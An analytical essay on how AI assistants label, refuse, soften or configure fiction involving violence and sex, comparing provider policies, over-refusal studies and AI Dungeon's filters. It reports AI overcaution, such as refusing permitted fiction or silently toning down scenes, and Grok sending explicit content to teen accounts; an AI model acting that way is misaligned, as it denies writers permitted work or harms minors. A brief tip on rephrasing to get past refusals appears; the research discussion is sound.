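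The formula treats every unwanted story alike, but the ones a filter misses are probably not typical. In the passage study, classifiers trained on the passages were right more often about those that all three annotators had flagged than about those that only two had flagged. The stories a filter misses may therefore be milder on average than the ones it hides.

### Request, plan or finished text

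Classifiers for AO3 can use only the finished story. An AI provider also has the user's request and can have the model write an outline first, so it could label the request, the outline, or the story. None of the studies above compared these options, but each has fairly clear strengths and weaknesses.

Labeling the request takes little compute and gives a result before the story exists. If a novelist asks for a chapter in which an officer tortures a prisoner, the label is obvious. But if the user only asks the model to continue the story, the request gives no indication of what the next scene will contain. The model may also leave requested violence off the page, or add a sexual assault that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's guide suggests separate labels for what a text depicts and what a user requests. One of its examples is a request for a sales message with ten links, which would be labeled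 as a request for spam even though the request itself isn't spam.

An outline gives more detail about the plot, and a label based on it lets the user change her mind before the model writes the scene. But the outline gives little idea of how graphic the writing will be, and the model may depart from it.

Anyone who reads the story later needs a label based on the finished text, because only that text shows what the story contains. But the user who requested it must then either wait for the whole chapter or start reading before the label is ready. A provider could show a provisional label based on the request or outline and correct it once the text is finished.

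Comparing the two labels would also alert the novelist to anything in the chapter that she hadn't asked for.

### Stories that change course

In an interactive story, the user and the assistant take turns writing. A story that starts as a road trip may become a kidnapping on the thirtieth turn, making a label from the first turn wrong. The classifier therefore has to recheck the story as it grows.

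An automatic labeler needs to check earlier turns as well as the newest passage. "He nodded to the sergeant again" is harmless unless an earlier turn established that the sergeant is holding a prisoner's head under water. A character's age may be mentioned in the second turn and a sex scene may occur in the fortieth, and neither passage alone would call for AO3's "Underage Sex" warning.

The most thorough method is to recheck the whole story after every turn, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. If each turn adds 300 words, a 50-turn story is 15,000 words long, but the classifier would have to process 382,500 words in total. Another method takes less computation: keep a short record of important facts, such as the characters' ages and who is a captive, and check each new passage against it. However, later checks may miss anything left out of the record.

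Repeated checks also give the classifier more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 2% chance of producing a false label and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label in 50 turns is 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same ambiguous detail might cause several errors. Repetition also improves recall. If a scene lasts three turns and each check independently has a 60% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. A provider could reduce false labels by requiring two positive checks before labeling the story, but a suicide that takes up a single paragraph might then go unlabeled.

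## When AI assistants refuse to write fiction, and what refusal costs

An automatic labeler can't label a scene that the assistant refuses to write. AI companies set out what their assistants will write in usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the product, and some also publish a description of how the model should respond. Either document can contain fixed prohibitions and defaults that depend on context. The war novelist may get her torture chapter past a default by explaining her book, but not past a fixed prohibition.

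### The rules at four companies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The only content that a model must never produce, even in fiction, is sexual content involving minors. In one example, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his math teacher. The model should refuse, but it may offer a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences that leaves out sexual detail.

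By default, OpenAI's models should not write erotica, non-consensual sex or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. The war novel ought to qualify as art. But in another example, a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a version that isn't explicit. OpenAI doesn't explain why the artistic exception doesn't cover that story, so the exception may be narrower than it sounds.

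The Spec also ranks its rules by who can change them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override a root rule in any conversation. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule. The default on erotica and gore is a system rule, which OpenAI can change but users and outside developers cannot. The novelist can therefore supply context but can't switch the default off.

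Two other root rules affect fiction less obviously. A model must not give detailed, usable instructions for making weapons or drugs, even inside a story. It also must not produce slurs or demeaning language about protected groups, except in critical, analytical or educational contexts. Unlike the exception for gore, this one doesn't mention art. An officer in a colonial war would use such language, so a novelist who wants realistic dialogue for him depends on the model treating a novel critical of him as a critical context.

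OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), add that it "adjusts some behavioral defaults," but don't list them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two latest versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 wording is thus a good guide to OpenAI's approach, though the default on erotica or gore may have changed.

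Anthropic is stricter about sex. Its usage policy of September 15, 2025 prohibits depictions of sex acts, content about sexual fetishes, and erotic chats, and it also restricts gratuitous gore. *Claude’s constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the behavior of the company's general-access models. It absolutely forbids child sexual abuse material but leaves most decisions about fiction to Claude's judgment. If a user wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could misuse the details. The constitution also counts refusing to engage with fiction as overcaution, which conflicts with the usage policy when a literary novel includes an explicit love scene.

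In its undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google says Gemini should not describe "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional," and should avoid erotica and depictions of rape. Google adds that context matters and that it considers artistic uses, among others. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* applies to users, and bans, for example, content created for pornography or sexual gratification. Search Engine Journal reported that Google had added possible exceptions for artistic and educational work. This is close to Wattpad's test of purpose.

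SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI, makes the Grok chatbot and has the loosest written rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since August 14, prohibits sexualizing children and depicting the likenesses of real people in a sexual context. It doesn't ban sexual or violent fiction about invented adults, but it also doesn't promise that Grok will write such fiction, and it forbids users from bypassing any safeguards they encounter.

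| Company | Fixed prohibition | Sex between adult characters | Graphic violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | sexual content involving minors | explicit scenes off by default; artistic exception | extreme gore off by default; artistic exception |
| Anthropic, September 2025 and January 2026 | child sexual abuse material | depictions of sex acts prohibited | gratuitous gore restricted; otherwise case by case |
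| Google, undated | sexualizing children | erotica and rape scenes avoided; artistic context considered | gratuitous violence avoided; artistic context considered |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | sexualizing children | no ban on invented adults | no ban on violent fiction |

Written rules are an imperfect guide to what a model does. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (January 2026) reported that Grok had made sexualized images of minors, apparently against its company's policy. Google admits that Gemini will sometimes break its guidelines. Users also complain that models refuse content the rules allow. One thread title on OpenAI's community forum includes "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." The user who posted it had asked ChatGPT what it would allow, which is weak evidence because a model can be wrong about its own rules.

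### Toned-down scenes and safe completions

The train story is an example of the most common alternative to flat refusal, which is to write a milder version of what the user asked for. In OpenAI's example, the reply begins with a notice that the model can't write sexually explicit content. The notice matters because if an assistant has the officer lose his nerve without one, the novelist may think that the model writes badly or that her instructions were unclear, and waste an hour rewording them. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," and softening a scene without saying so comes close to that.

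OpenAI also lets its models translate, summarize or correct the grammar of text that a user supplies, even if the result would otherwise be restricted. The model may not add new disallowed content, and the exception never covers sexual content involving minors. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little additional ability to do harm. The novelist could therefore write the torture scene herself and have the assistant correct the punctuation, but she couldn't ask it to make the scene more brutal than the default allows.

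The larger change came in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a pyrotechnician or a bomber. The newer training judges the answer instead. It gives each answer a score for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with the product:

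reward = s × h

Suppose a crime writer asks for a scene in which a pharmacist poisons her husband, and the reward for each response is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. The scores here are invented for illustration. A scene with the exact drug and dose might be perfectly helpful but unsafe, so its reward is 0 × 1 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A tense scene that leaves the dose vague could get 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so training pushes the model toward it. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a dangerous answer.

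OpenAI made safe completion the standard refusal style in the Spec on September 12, 2025, and still tests for it. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions for all users and for users under 18.

Removing dangerous details works better for the poisoning than for the torture. A crime novel loses little without a real dose, since few readers would know the difference. The torture chapter has no dangerous detail to remove. If the company's rules treat the cruelty itself as the problem, the safest response is to write a less cruel scene, but the novelist may have wanted the chapter to be hard to read.

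### How often assistants refuse fiction

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of AI rules on mainstream fiction, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT write a script from each of 3,309 plot summaries from the first seasons of 100 popular American television shows. They then ran the scripts through the classifier that OpenAI offers developers for detecting content that may break its rules. The classifier flagged about 18% of the generated scripts and 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows.

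The model did write the scripts, so the flags don't count as refusals. Its scripts were flagged less often than the broadcast ones, 18% against 69%, which suggests that they were milder, although the broadcast scripts are also longer and so give a classifier more text to flag. A show's age rating and genre were both significantly related to its chance of being flagged, which is roughly what a reader would want from a labeler. A developer who used the same flags to block text would have blocked most of the broadcast scripts.

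*OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang, Stoica and Hsieh (2025), is a broader test that counts refusals directly. It contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in ten categories that include violence and sexual content. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Those models are all old now, and a better model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests more easily.

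These tests are weak evidence of how assistants handle novels. Most of the prompts are short questions, whereas a novelist often meets refusal in the middle of a long exchange, after the assistant has already written several chapters. The tests would probably count a scene that cuts away before the explicit part as an answer, so their refusal totals leave out the toned-down scenes that have replaced many flat refusals. Over-refusals are also hard to count because the providers' rules are open to interpretation. Two careful people could disagree about whether violence is "gratuitous" or a context is "artistic," so a researcher first has to decide what the rules allowed.

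### Whether some stories meet more refusals

Interviews with writers suggest that safety measures don't affect everyone's material equally. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love, Mathewson and Mohamed held workshops, some at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, with 20 professional comedians who used AI in their work. Participants tried writing material with chatbots and discussed the results. Many found the material bland, and one compared it to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s. Some objected that the safety filtering erased minority perspectives and called this a form of censorship. One participant described a chatbot that would write a comic monologue about a white man but refused to write one about an Asian woman.

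In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan, Coenen and Burnam (2022) commissioned 13 professional writers to use a Google tool. One was writing about a lesbian relationship. The tool never refused, but it kept suggesting that she add a male character or have the two women talk about friendship. Patterns learned from ordinary text could explain these suggestions as well as any safety rule could, and a content setting that only switched off refusals would not stop them.

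Dorn, Kezar, Morstatter and Lerman (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five language models on sentences that used LGBTQ+ slurs without intending insult. The models did worst on sentences that appeared to come from members of the group the slur refers to, with F1 scores of 0.24 or lower. A filter built on such a model would be prone to block dialogue in which two trans friends tease each other. But the study used short social media texts, not stories, and the models judged harm rather than writing fiction.

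None of this establishes how often assistants refuse queer fiction today. Researchers could test this simply and directly by writing a few hundred requests for love scenes, changing only the characters' genders, and comparing how often an assistant refused or toned down each version. The results would show whether the assistant ignores the characters' gender, as AO3's committee promises to do with ratings.

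AI companies' content rules give reason to expect refusals of stories about trauma. Google lists depictions of rape and sexual abuse under the same heading as pornography, and OpenAI's default groups non-consensual sex with erotica. A survivor's novel therefore starts in the same category as a pornographic story, and she depends on the model to recognize it as art. If the character was a child at the time, OpenAI permits non-graphic references to abuse in a personal account of harm if the tone is factual, which is a strange requirement for a memoir and even more so for a novel.

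### How people react to a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured reactions to refusals by showing 480 participants a total of 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The study varied both the user's reason for asking and the way the assistant responded. The way the assistant refused affected participants' reactions far more than whether the user had an innocent reason for asking. Partial compliance, in which the assistant gave general information without usable details, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine models in the study rarely responded this way by default, and reward models, which score answers during training, tended to undervalue such responses.

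This supports safe completions, but the requests were for potentially harmful information. A person who asks how locks work may be satisfied with the principle, whereas a novelist who asks for an interrogation scene already has a general account of it in her outline. The participants were also rating responses, so the researchers couldn't observe whether anyone abandoned a project or went to another provider. For fiction, the benefit of a partial answer may be smaller than half, and it probably depends on whether the missing part was the point of the scene.

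### How much of assistant use is fiction

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Requests to write fiction made up 1.4% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.4% would be roughly 250 million requests for fiction each week.

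The results were very different in an older dataset, WildChat, a collection of a million chats with OpenAI models through a free website that required no account. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari, Lee et al., 2024) examined conversations from WildChat and found that creative composition was the most common use, followed by sexual role-play. WildChat probably overstates the demand, because people who want to write something embarrassing have good reason to prefer a site that doesn't require an account. The ChatGPT figures may understate it, since people who expect a refusal stop asking, and some will have moved to services with looser rules.

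Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reported that romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. That number is a poor measure of how many people would like such fiction, because Anthropic's policy prohibits erotic chats and the study excluded ordinary story-writing.

Neither of the large company studies breaks fiction down by theme. About 13% of stories on AO3 contain graphic violence, according to the fan fiction research on automatic labeling. If the share were the same for fiction requests to ChatGPT, about 33 million messages a week would involve graphic violence, and wrongly refusing one in a hundred of them would mean 330,000 mistakes a week. The true share could easily be half or double that, because ChatGPT's users include many parents asking for bedtime stories.

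### The case for caution

Providers are cautious partly because many of their customers are businesses. OpenAI's first Model Spec, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, told models to avoid whatever "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting," such as erotica and extreme gore. A bank that builds a help desk on the model doesn't want it describing an interrogation at a customer's request. But the bank's needs have no bearing on what a novelist writes on her own account. OpenAI has since moved from a workplace standard to one that takes context into account.

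The same model also answers many different people. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. This approach favors refusing a request for a nerve-gas recipe in a thriller, even if 999 of every 1,000 senders are novelists. It favors writing the torture chapter, because the one sender who isn't a novelist would learn almost nothing useful from an invented scene.

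The disagreement is largely about the relative cost of mistakes. Let q be the chance that writing a scene does harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of refusing someone harmless. Writing the scene has an expected cost of qH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Refusal is the better choice when qH > (1 − q)C, which is the same as:

q > C / (C + H)

Under this formula, the provider should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1% if the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, or above 20% if it would be only four times as bad. Giving a partial answer instead of a full refusal lowers C, which also lowers the threshold, so a provider that gets better at softening scenes has a reason to soften more of them.

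A company and its users weigh the harm from a scene and the loss from a refusal differently. A shocking scene can bring the company bad publicity or a lawsuit, while a refusal mainly hurts the writer, who usually just closes the window. Fiction is also a small part of the business. A company could sensibly be more cautious than is best for everyone, even if nobody there believes that torture scenes are harmful. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a principle against taking such caution too far. OpenAI argues that if its models obeyed instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

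The studies of refusal don't provide a value for C. They measured irritation and flagged scripts, and recorded comedians' complaints, but didn't track books that were abandoned or made worse. Their findings show that refusal has drawbacks, but not that these outweigh a serious harm, even an unlikely one.

The providers' case for refusal is strongest for minors, because H is high and a company often doesn't know who is typing. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses sexualized or violent immersive role-play. Grok has weaker limits, and Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, found that its companion characters engaged in explicit erotic role-play. Over long conversations, even the companions built for teenagers began sending explicit content to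 teen accounts. The app also sent notifications to continue sexual scenes and rewarded daily use with special clothing for the characters.

Much of the harm in that report comes from a product designed to keep people coming back, which is a very different case from an adult asking for one chapter of a war novel. But the teen accounts are a real objection to simply dropping the default. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* adds that Grok used sexually violent language even in "Kids Mode". OpenAI's planned adult mode depends on separating adults from teenagers more reliably than that.

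## How an AI assistant can follow a user's content settings

Suppose a provider knows that a user is an adult and lets her choose what its assistant writes. She saves three settings: the assistant may write graphic violence, must leave out sexual violence, and should ask her before a story turns to suicide. On AO3, she could filter out sexual violence by excluding a warning from her search results. An assistant has no finished stories to search, so the provider has to apply her settings while the model writes. The provider can do this in four main ways and can combine them.

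### Layered instructions

The simplest way is to write out the user's choices in words and place them before the conversation. The provider of the model sets the outer limits. The developer, meaning the company whose app runs on the model, adjusts the defaults within those limits, and might loosen them for a horror game or tighten them for a homework app. The user then chooses from what the developer allows. A theme is allowed only if the provider, the developer and the user all permit it.

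OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of default that users can change. Defaults about style can shift with the context, so a story may become darker because the user's own passages do. Defaults that users rely on more heavily, such as truthfulness, change only when someone explicitly asks. Content settings should work like the second kind, because writing a menacing villain should not be enough to allow sexual violence.

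Instructions can fail in several ways. A user can't override a rule set above her level, such as OpenAI's October 2025 default against extreme gore. Her wording may also be too vague, since "graphic violence" doesn't settle whether she wants to see a severed head. And even a model trained to rank instructions by their source may follow them badly. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) found that giving GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had apparently trained this way, written settings and sample answers made it worse at keeping to the settings. Current models follow instructions much better, but a long story still gives them many chances to make mistakes.

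### Training a model to obey written settings

Zhang and colleagues responded by training models specifically for this task. Their settings are written as a "safety config," a plain-language description of what a model may and may not write. They started with about 40,000 requests, both harmless and risky, and sorted the risks into eight categories. They paired each request with several configs, some of which allowed the requested content and some of which didn't. Two versions of GPT-4o, one with its safety training removed, then wrote a range of responses.

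A judging model listed the risks in each response and gave it error points: 0.1 for each risk category the config allowed, 3 for each one it didn't, and 1 for failing to address the request. If a user asks for an interrogation scene under a config that allows violence but not sexual content, responses are scored as follows.

| Response | Error points |
| --- | --- |
| A scene that answers the request without any violence | 0 |
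| A violent scene | 0.1 |
| A refusal | 1 |
| A violent scene that also contains sexual content | 3.1 |

The researchers built 122,000 pairs of responses in which the preferred response had fewer points and contained nothing the config excluded. They trained the model first to imitate the preferred responses and then to favor them over the others. The rule correctly ranks the violent scene above a refusal, but it also ranks a nonviolent scene slightly above the violent one. A model trained this way may therefore still tone down violence a little, even when the user has allowed it.

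To measure the results, Zhang and colleagues scored each response for helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and for compliance, s, which is 1 if the response keeps to the config and -1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of the products:

CoSA-Score = average of h × s

A refusal adds nothing because its h is 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on configs of a type used in its training.

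| Method | CoSA-Score | Helpful and within the config | Helpful but in breach of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Config and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained to follow configs | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained, with a filter on the output | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

Training nearly doubled the share of useful answers but also nearly tripled the share of breaches, because a model that refuses less has more opportunities to break the rules. On configs involving kinds of risk held out of training, breaches rose to 8.0%. In the CoSA-Score, one breach cancels one good answer, but a user who excluded sexual violence because of her own past might think one such scene outweighs fifty good answers. By her standard, the model with only the config and examples in its prompt would be the best of the three, because it had the fewest breaches.

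Specialists also wrote 200 requests for five imaginary organizations, including a game studio that allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A human judge found that 77% of the trained model's answers were helpful and followed the config, while 8% were helpful but violated it. The model did worst on requests that mixed allowed and excluded content, such as two friends dueling with wooden swords in one scene and having sex in another. Fiction often mixes content like this, but only 21 of the 200 requests did.

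Zhang and colleagues want authorized people, such as safety experts at a game company, to submit configs for the provider to review. End users would not write their own configs or have direct access to the adjustable model. A personal settings page could come close to this if the provider reviewed each menu option in advance. The provider couldn't review every combination, though, since ten themes with three choices each make 59,049 combinations.

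Later work has improved the parts of this method. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a model that reads a config and scores responses against it, for use in training other models. On answers to the same 200 requests, it reached an F1 of 0.946, against 0.859 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They also tested the model on responses that broke a single rule, and it marked 84% of them as unsafe. It still marked about 72% as unsafe when they deleted the rule, but only about 14% when they replaced the rule with an explicit permission. Leaving "graphic violence" off a product's list of forbidden themes may therefore not be enough to allow it.

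*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PACT, that comes closer to a menu of themes. PACT first checks a request against a fixed list of serious risks. If it finds none, it checks the user's own policy, which assigns each theme an action: comply, redirect or reject. On themes absent from its training, PACT scored 0.885 when the assigned action was to comply, while the best of the other models tested scored 0.541. It did slightly worse than some of them when the action was to redirect. Without the explicit classification step, PACT's average score on these themes fell from 0.557 to 0.234, but a mistake at that step ruins the steps that follow. PACT also has no action for asking the user, so it couldn't carry out the choice about suicide.

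An example from the same paper shows the problem with a fixed list that is too broad. A user asks for a speech that calls a cultural taboo "primitive" to justify colonial exploitation. PACT matches the request to a risk on its fixed list and responds with a lecture about colonialism. The officer in the colonial war novel would give that speech, but no setting could help the novelist get it.

Some researchers put the settings into small add-on modules instead of the prompt. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates a module for whichever subset of safety policies someone chooses. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes modules that let a provider adjust the strength of a model's safety training at the time of use, but a single setting for overall strength wouldn't help someone who wants more of one theme and none of another.

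### A separate classifier with thresholds

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and have a classifier check its text. The system blocks a passage if the classifier's probability for a category reaches that category's threshold.

Google's *Safety settings* explains how developers can adjust the content filters in the Gemini API, which they use to build on Google's models. They can set a threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. The strictest setting blocks anything with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, and the loosest turns the filter off. These filters are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models' own training enough for most purposes. Developers can't adjust the protections for child safety.

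These settings couldn't carry out any of the user's three choices. There is no category for graphic violence in fiction or for suicide, and "sexually explicit" doesn't separate rape from a love scene. The thresholds also depend on the probability the classifier assigns to harmful content rather than its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up," although most people would consider the slashing worse. The strictest level could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

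Turning off a filter also doesn't stop the model from refusing a request. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters act as a barrier but "don't directly influence the model's behavior." When a filter blocks a response, the developer receives an error and none of the text. A help desk can tolerate this, but a novelist would lose a whole chapter because of one paragraph and wouldn't know which paragraph triggered the filter.

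Other classifiers are more flexible. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a provider choose the categories and set a sensitivity between 0 and 1 for each request, so the provider could apply different settings to every user. It still needs a category for each theme, and its accuracy is subject to the limits of automatic labeling.

### The 2021 filter on AI Dungeon, and routing

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. In 2021, a filter used by its developer, Latitude, went badly wrong even though almost everyone agreed with the filter's purpose.

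OpenAI, then the game's only supplier of language models, had found that some players were generating sexual stories about children. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked fantasy violence and sex between adults. Latitude rushed out its own filter in April. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database.

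The filter also banned people automatically, some by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the AI had written. Latitude had trained the model on unsafe stories without screening them properly, and OpenAI's underlying model had been trained on unsafe material too. To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude had staff read private stories. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* estimated that almost half of the players were involved with adult stories, so the staff were likely to see a great deal of legal and very personal writing. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported that the game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

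Much of this damage came from what Latitude did after the filter flagged something. A false alarm is only a nuisance if the game just tries another sentence, but when it can lead to a ban and a stranger reading the story, players have good reason to avoid anything the filter might misread. Latitude stopped the manual reviews in August 2021 and later apologized.

That month it also adopted the fourth technique, routing. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that input that triggered OpenAI's filter no longer stopped the game but went to Latitude's own, slower models. Later, a player's settings also determined which models they could use. According to an earlier version of the game's help text, Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, ChatGPT was available only on the two stricter settings.

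Routing a request to a more permissive model can produce scenes that the original model was trained to refuse, which no instruction or threshold can make it write. But the new model, which another company may run, must receive the story so far, and the prose may change noticeably in the middle of a scene. Routing also works only for permissions. A more permissive model will write the violence that the user allowed, but it still needs instructions or a filter to leave out the sexual violence that she excluded.

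### AI Dungeon's settings today

AI Dungeon now has three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, which Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. An outside company's classifier scores what the AI writes against the player's level. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* says the game writes several replies at once so that it can show another if one fails. The replies continue the same plot, so several will probably fail together when a story has been building toward an assault. If their failures were independent, three replies that each had a 20% chance of failing would all fail less than 1% of the time.

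The levels bundle themes that people may want to separate. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that Safe prevents sexual, hateful, violent and "triggering" content, and that Mature doesn't limit such content. No level fits a user who wants violence without sexual violence. She can write her own instructions to the AI, but then she relies on the model to follow them.

Even on the Mature setting, the model sometimes refuses to continue. Latitude attributes this to the model's training, not to Latitude's filter, and advises players to try again or to tell the AI that it is a writing assistant. The setting therefore controls only part of the system, although players might reasonably assume it controls all of it.

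The one fixed filter is now much narrower. According to Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*, it is meant to catch only content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Triggering it brings no penalty, and a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button to continue, which also sends the story for anonymous review. Elsewhere, Latitude promises that humans never review such cases. Both statements can be true if software does the reviewing, but players who remember 2021 would want to know whether it does.

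### A session with three settings

To carry out all three of the user's choices, a system would have to combine these methods. Before each turn, it would plan the next passage and compare the plan with her settings. It would then write the passage and have a classifier check the text before she saw it. If the first check caught 80% of the unwanted scenes and the second caught 90% of the rest, 2% would reach her.

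Suppose she is playing a courier in an occupied city.

| Turn | Where the plot is heading | What applies | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Soldiers beat the courier's brother | graphic violence allowed | continues, and shows the beating |
| 14 | A drunken officer locks the courier in his room | sexual violence excluded | changes the plot or cuts away |
| 22 | The brother gives away his belongings and says goodbye | consult her about suicide | asks |
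| 31 | The user starts a sex scene with a character who is 15 | the provider's fixed rule | stops the scene |

At turn 6, the system only has to avoid unnecessary caution. Her written settings should explicitly allow graphic violence, for the reason Jiang and colleagues found. If the model still refuses, the system can route the scene to another model.

Turn 14 is harder because "exclude" could mean that the story doesn't show the assault or that the assault never happens. Cutting from the closing door to the next morning would satisfy a user who only wants to avoid reading the assault, but not one who wants a story without it. AO3's warning has the same ambiguity, since it covers only what the story shows. The settings page should let users choose between the two meanings. Until the user chooses, the system should apply the stricter one and have an air raid interrupt the officer.

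Even then, she has already read the buildup. A better system would notice at turn 12 that the plot was heading this way and send the officer somewhere else. But if it changed the plot every time a door was locked, no villain could be alone with a prisoner, and the occupation would start to seem unrealistically safe.

At turn 22, the brother might be planning to kill himself or leaving for the front. If the system asks the user about suicide because of the goodbye alone, it may raise a painful subject for no reason. It could instead write the next passage without showing it, and ask only if the classifier finds a suicide in it. The system can briefly tell her that the story is approaching a subject she wanted to be consulted about, and offer to show it, keep it out of view or take the story another way. Asking unavoidably gives away some of the plot. The system must also establish whether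 her answer covers only this scene or the rest of the story too.

At turn 31 her settings don't matter. The system should tell her plainly that it can't write the scene and let her resume from an earlier point, without deleting the other thirty turns.

The user's settings can also conflict with what she types. If she writes that the officer attacks the courier, her latest instruction contradicts her stored one. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the rules from February 2025, under which later instructions generally override earlier ones from the same source. That is sensible when she changes her mind about a character's name, but riskier when she set an exclusion to protect herself, perhaps on a calmer day. In that case, the system should confirm that she wants to lift the exclusion for this story.

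### Changing the story instead of hiding it

An archive's filter can be wrong about what a story contains, but the story is already finished. A generator has to predict where a plot is going as it writes, and that prediction affects where the plot goes.

An assistant that applies a reader's content settings as it writes can let her keep much more than a filter would. On AO3, a reader who excludes the "Torture" tag won't see a twenty-chapter novel that has the tag because of a single chapter. An assistant could write her the same novel with that chapter changed. However, she may not know how her settings have affected the book. AO3's filters never alter an author's work, whereas an assistant following her settings can make every villain less cruel.

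In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the config came from an imaginary publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that didn't allow alcohol, and the request was for a story about someone who opens a bar. The model wrote about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea, and explained within the story that alcohol was prohibited. This suits the publisher, but a writer who had forgotten the setting would wonder why the model had left alcohol out of a story about a bar.

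Announcing each change would defeat the purpose, because a note saying that the officer was about to commit a rape brings the rape back into the story. It would be better to list the changes in a record that the user can choose to open.

### Defaults and forgotten settings

Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings page. AI Dungeon starts players on Safe for their own stories and shows them other people's stories rated up to Teen. Latitude keeps these two settings separate because some players write explicit stories but don't want to see other people's. An AI assistant that both writes and recommends fiction would need the same separation.

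A strict default protects people who haven't thought about what content they want, but it makes ordinary war fiction harder to write for anyone who doesn't know the setting exists. The assistant could avoid both unwanted content and needless restriction by asking the user when a theme first comes up, but asking about every theme would repeatedly interrupt the story. It makes sense to ask only about a few themes that upset many people and to use a moderate default for the rest.

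People also forget what they chose. AI Dungeon's level applies to the whole account, so a player who picks Mature for a horror story will still be on Mature when he starts a fairy tale with his niece. Someone who blocks suicide after a friend's death may find years later that her tragedies always end in reconciliation because the block is still on. AO3 has the opposite problem, because it doesn't save a reader's filters from one search to the next. A provider could avoid both problems by saving the settings, showing them in one line at the start of each story and letting the user change them for that story only.

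### What stored preferences reveal

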